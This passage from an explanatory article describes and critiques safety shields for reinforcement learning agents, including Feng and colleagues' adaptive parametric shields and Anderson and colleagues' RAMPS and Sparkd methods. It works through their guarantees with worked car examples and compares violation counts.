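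An inductive invariant avoids this trade-off because a step that stays inside it ensures that another safe step exists. But Revel can prove an invariant only because someone has supplied a model in advance.

### Proving the shield before the details are known

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to keep the unlimited guarantee while letting the agent learn about its environment. They do not discuss Revel or Spice, but their criticisms of earlier shields apply to both. Shields that analyse actions as the agent runs, as Spice does, mostly look only a limited number of steps ahead. A fixed model like Revel's has to be conservative when details are uncertain, which can make the agent too cautious. The researchers blame these trade-offs partly on the aim of computing shields fully automatically.

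They instead have an expert write a model with unknown quantities and prove the shield safe for all values within some bounds. In one example, a train has to stop before a given point without knowing exactly how strongly its brakes will work. If the brakes are sure to slow it by at least 0.5 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 20 metres per second may need up to 400 metres to stop. If measurements show that the minimum is 0.8, it needs at most 250 metres, and the shield can let it brake later. The proof covers both cases, so nobody has to redo it.

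Because measurements are noisy, each tighter bound may be wrong. The user therefore sets a total failure probability ε in advance, and each update uses up part of it. Once none is left, the bounds stop changing, but the shield keeps working. The whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts, whereas Spice's guaranteed probability of safety falls with every step. The agent can learn when to use parts of ε and which measurements to combine, but it has to choose without seeing their values. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones and make the bounds look tighter than they are.

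Feng and colleagues tested the method in four case studies, including trains on unknown slopes and an aircraft avoiding another that may not follow the standard collision-avoidance rules. Their shielded agents never crashed. Without a shield, the aircraft agent crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in testing. The adaptive shields also earned more reward than fixed ones in every case, and shielding added at most 15% to the running time.

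This method requires expert labour, which Spice was meant to avoid. Somebody has to know the form of the equations and write a model that contains the true environment. The proofs are less of an obstacle, since 27 of the 32 needed little or no human help and an experienced user could finish each of the others in under an hour.

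## What has he worked on since joining Reed College?

Anderson's earliest listed courses at Reed date from autumn 2023. His website lists five courses up to spring 2025: two introductory ones, deep learning, programming languages and computer systems. In January 2026, Reed College's *Departments 2025-26* (2026) listed him as one of six members of the computer science department. He also sits on the radiation safety and reactor operations committees, according to Reed College's *Faculty Committees 2025-26* (2026).

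He also supervises student theses. Reed College's *Training Self-Driving Cars to Navigate Neighborhoods* (2025) describes one by Gabriel Sasu, which tests the safety of reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The thesis's title refers to Lagrange multipliers, which penalize an agent for breaking a rule and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Such penalties are a common alternative to shields, and Anderson's latest papers compare their shields with methods of this general kind.

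Those two papers, both from 2026, introduce shields called RAMPS and Sparkd. Anderson wrote them with Abhinav Verma, who had also worked on Revel, and with Tanmay Ambadkar and Darshan Chudiwal of Verma's group at Pennsylvania State University. Both papers list Anderson third, after Ambadkar and Chudiwal, so neither should count as mainly his work. But both shields build on Spice and, like it, use a learned model to find the safe action closest to the one the network proposes.

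### The problem of scale

The state of the car on the straight road is a single number, its speed, while the state of a simulated humanoid robot consists of 348 numbers. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues note in the Sparkd paper, *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, that earlier shields that relied on formal analysis often handled states of four numbers or fewer.

In *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (RAMPS, 2026), the same four authors blame the way these shields model the environment. The shields divide the possible states into regions and fit a separate linear model to each. If each number describing a state has its range cut into three, two numbers give 9 regions, but the 17 numbers that describe a simulated running cheetah give about 129 million.

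Anderson had already run into this limit in his dissertation, where Spice could not find safe actions on a task from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot problems. The dissertation's last method, MSSC, addresses this by using a neural network to judge safety and also learning its backup policy. Neural networks handle many variables better, but the guarantee is weaker. RAMPS and Sparkd return to formal analysis and change the environment model instead.

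### One linear model

RAMPS fits one linear model to the whole environment:

    next state = A × state + B × action + c + error

The agent's experience determines the matrices A and B and the constant c. In the simplest version, RAMPS finds them by linear regression.

A walking robot doesn't behave linearly, so the second version adds features to the state. This idea comes from the mathematics of Koopman operators, and a small system shows how it works:

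    x' = 0.9x
    y' = 0.5y + x²

The square makes this system nonlinear. Adding a third variable, w = x², gives w' = 0.81w and y' = 0.5y + w, so all three equations are linear. Many systems need infinitely many extra features to be described exactly by linear equations, so in practice a neural network learns a limited number that work reasonably well.

Either model will be wrong to some degree, so RAMPS estimates ε, a bound on the error in a single step, and plans for the worst error within that bound. As the agent gathers more data, RAMPS refits the model and re-estimates ε. A better model has a smaller ε, which lets the agent explore more freely.

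### The barrier condition

The shield in RAMPS is a control barrier function, a tool from control theory that limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. The margin is the distance from the current state to that edge. For the car, whose speed v must not exceed 1, the margin is 1 − v. After each step, at least a fraction λ of the margin must remain. If λ is 0.5, the car may use up to half of its remaining margin in each step.

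RAMPS imposes this condition on several future steps at once and subtracts an error term that grows with each step. In the car's case, the noise contributes 0.01 after one step and 0.02 after two. At a speed of 0.9, the margin is 0.1, and with λ = 0.5 the conditions for two steps are

    0.1 − 0.1a₀ − 0.01 ≥ 0.05               so  a₀ ≤ 0.4
    0.1 − 0.1a₀ − 0.1a₁ − 0.02 ≥ 0.025      so  a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.55

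If the network proposes an acceleration of 1, RAMPS reduces it to 0.4, while Spice would allow at least 0.8. Spice's limits are those the barrier condition gives when λ = 0, so RAMPS makes the car slow its approach earlier. If λ were 1, the margin could never shrink, and the car would have to brake at every step to allow for noise.

All these conditions are linear in the actions, so finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. RAMPS plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first and discards the rest. The shield's average time per step ranged from 0.23 milliseconds for a pendulum to 0.40 milliseconds for a four-legged robot.

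Looking several steps ahead matters most when an action takes time to have an effect. A motor pushing a pendulum changes the pendulum's speed at the next step but its angle only at the step after that. If the safety rule limits the angle, a one-step check can't help, because the current action doesn't affect the next angle. RAMPS always looks far enough ahead for the action to affect what the safety rule limits.

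Beyond that minimum, RAMPS uses the longest horizon, up to five steps, for which a safe plan exists. Suppose a car that cannot brake is travelling at 0.97. With λ = 0.5, coasting satisfies the conditions for one and two steps, but not for three, because by then noise could use up the whole margin of 0.03. RAMPS therefore uses two steps and allows an acceleration of at most 0.025. Any plan that works for a long horizon also works for a shorter one, so a binary search finds the longest without trying them all. If no safe plan exists for the shortest horizon, a backup policy chooses the action.

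### What RAMPS guarantees

Ambadkar and his co-authors prove that the agent never leaves the safe set if, at every step, the shield finds a plan and the model's error stays within ε.

The first condition can fail even after a permitted action. If the car at 0.97 accelerates by 0.025 and the noise is at its worst, it reaches 0.9825, where no horizon works. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such cases in advance, and report that the shield found a plan in more than 98% of steps. It never needed the backup policy for the pendulum or the humanoid. But in the other tasks, even a 1% failure rate would leave ten of every thousand steps outside the theorem.

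The second condition rests on data. RAMPS measures the model's errors on examples kept out of training and derives ε from them. If ε is the error that a fraction q of N independent measurements do not exceed, the probability δ of a larger error at a new step is at most

    1 − q + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + 1/(4 × 2^(1/3) × N^(2/3))

Over K steps, the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − Kδ, provided the shield finds a plan each time. Ambadkar and colleagues got their best results with the 99th percentile (q = 0.99). With 10,000 measurements, δ is about 4.7%, so the guaranteed probability falls to zero within 22 steps. Unlimited data would extend this to only 100 steps. A higher percentile would help but would also make the shield more cautious. Since training takes many thousands of steps, the theorem cannot explain why an agent stays safe for a whole run. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields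 have a much stronger guarantee in this respect, because their failure probability covers the entire run.

The formula also assumes that the measured errors are typical of those the agent will meet. As the agent learns, it visits new states where the model may be less accurate. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (2026), a two-page summary, points out that refitting the model reduces this problem. However, the new data always reach the model after some delay.

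### How RAMPS performed

The evidence from simulation is more encouraging. The team tested RAMPS on a pendulum and four walking or running robots, and compared it with Spice and with SauteRL, CUP and P3O, which try to keep a measure of unsafe behavior low. They tried RAMPS with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. The table gives the average number of violations during training.

| Method | Pendulum | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
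|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SauteRL | 91 | 703 | 183 | 1,221 | 319 |
| CUP | 184 | 673 | 122 | 1,883 | 172 |
| P3O | 173 | 620 | 185 | 1,481 | 183 |
| Spice, linear model | 495 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Spice, Koopman model | 87 | 459 | 169 | failed | failed |
| RAMPS, linear model, PPO | 69 | 193 | 7 | 162 | 137 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, PPO | 53 | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, SAC | 25 | 49 | 21 | 242 | 11 |

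Ambadkar and colleagues report that RAMPS reduced violations by up to 90%. On the ant, for example, RAMPS with PPO had 111 violations, compared with 1,221 for the best competitor. They also report that RAMPS earned competitive rewards, often higher than the other methods did.

When both used a Koopman model, RAMPS had far fewer violations than Spice on the hopper and the cheetah, and it could train on the ant and the humanoid, where Spice failed. The shield must therefore account for much of the improvement. The Koopman model seems to matter more for reward than for safety. With the plain linear model, RAMPS had even fewer violations on the cheetah, but ε was larger, so the shield interfered more and the agent received less reward.

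The result for the 348-number humanoid is harder to interpret. With PPO, RAMPS did little better than CUP, whose result varied by about 90 violations between runs. The large improvement came only with SAC. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's tendency to become unstable when something else changes its actions. That is plausible, but the table has no SAC agent without a shield, so part of the drop to 11 violations may come from SAC itself.

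Results on a harder version of the humanoid task, which limited 21 speeds at once, are better evidence for the shield. RAMPS had 256 violations, while the cost-based methods had more than 3,000. RAMPS also earned a reward of about 5,000, compared with 500 for the others.

The team also changed parts of RAMPS to see which ones mattered. Without the error term, the agent kept breaking the rule whatever the other settings were. A high λ hurt both safety and reward because the shield often found no plan. Very long horizons also worsened the results, as they had for Spice.

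The researchers also tried to compare RAMPS with four other shields on the robots, including Banerjee and colleagues' planner. None of the four trained stably, and each had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

### Sparkd

Sparkd, which the team published at NFM, NASA's symposium on formal methods, works out the allowed actions with weakest preconditions, as Spice does, but always uses a Koopman model. The model keeps the original variables alongside the learned features, so a user can state the safety rule in ordinary terms such as speed or angle. The features don't depend on the rule, so the user can change the rule without retraining the model.

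Sparkd also differs from RAMPS when no plan is safe for the whole horizon. RAMPS shortens the horizon, whereas Sparkd always looks five steps ahead but lets the plan break the rule at later steps. It measures each breach with a number called slack and adds a penalty of a million times the total slack to the optimisation problem. The action that the agent carries out must have no slack.

Suppose again that the car cannot brake and is travelling at 0.97. Even if it coasts, noise could bring it to 1.01 after four steps and 1.02 after five. Spice would find no safe five-step plan and switch to its backup controller. Sparkd allows slack of 0.01 and 0.02 at those two steps, and it makes the car coast because any acceleration would add to the penalty. RAMPS, which ignores the later steps in this situation, would still allow a little acceleration.

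When Sparkd uses slack, however, Ambadkar and colleagues prove only that the next state is safe, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is again the chance that the model's error exceeds its bound. The guarantee covers all five steps only when there is no slack. An agent can therefore still reach a state where it has no safe action. Once the car's speed passes 0.99, for example, even coasting could break the limit at the next step. The algorithm requires zero slack on the first action but doesn't specify what to do when that is impossible.

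The paper justifies the Koopman model by citing a theorem that the approximation error goes to zero as the number of features grows. The theorem is about systems that evolve without any actions, so it gives only limited support. If an action a also affects x in the small example, so that x' = 0.9x + a, then the next value of x² includes the terms 1.8xa and a², and the system is no longer linear. Sparkd assumes that actions have a linear effect. The model's measured accuracy is a better guide. It explained 98% of the variation in the hopper's motion at one step ahead, 81% at five and 51% at 50, which is why the team chose a horizon of five steps.

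In tests, Sparkd had 161 violations on the hopper and 96 on the cheetah, while the best competitors had 620 and 271. Spice failed on both. In a car-following task, Sparkd had 14 violations and Spice had 74. On the pendulum, Sparkd had 87 and SauteRL had 91. The paper describes Sparkd as the safest method on all five tasks, but in its table Spice had no violations in car racing and Sparkd averaged 0.5.

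Sparkd earned less reward than some competing methods in car following and car racing. The racing result was partly due to the scoring. The agent loses points at every step until it finishes, and a violation ends the episode, so a car that crashes early can score higher than one that keeps driving safely.

The Sparkd paper doesn't test Sparkd without slack, but the RAMPS paper tests Spice with a Koopman model, which is much the same as Sparkd without slack. It had 459 violations on the hopper, compared with Sparkd's 161. This comparison is probably fair, because the three cost-based methods had almost identical counts on the hopper in both papers, and it suggests that slack helps a good deal. RAMPS with PPO and a Koopman model had 172 violations on this task, about the same as Sparkd.

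### Other shields from 2026

RAMPS and Sparkd represent the model's error as a band of fixed width around its prediction. They treat every outcome inside the band as possible, however unlikely, and use the failure probability δ to cover outcomes outside it.

Other researchers describe the uncertainty with probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a robust Markov decision process, in which the exact probabilities of moving from one state to another are unknown and an imaginary adversary chooses them from a permitted set. The shield stores its past observations and restricts the probabilities with which the agent may choose its actions, whereas RAMPS replaces an unsafe proposal with one specific action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model for its shield, as Anderson's work does, but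 that model is also a Markov decision process rather than a linear equation.

Probabilities are useful when an environment is truly random. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending badly, a worst-case shield has to block it whenever the bad outcome falls inside the band, while a probabilistic shield can take the low probability into account. For a robot with hundreds of continuously changing variables, a linear model helps by keeping each safety check a small optimisation problem.
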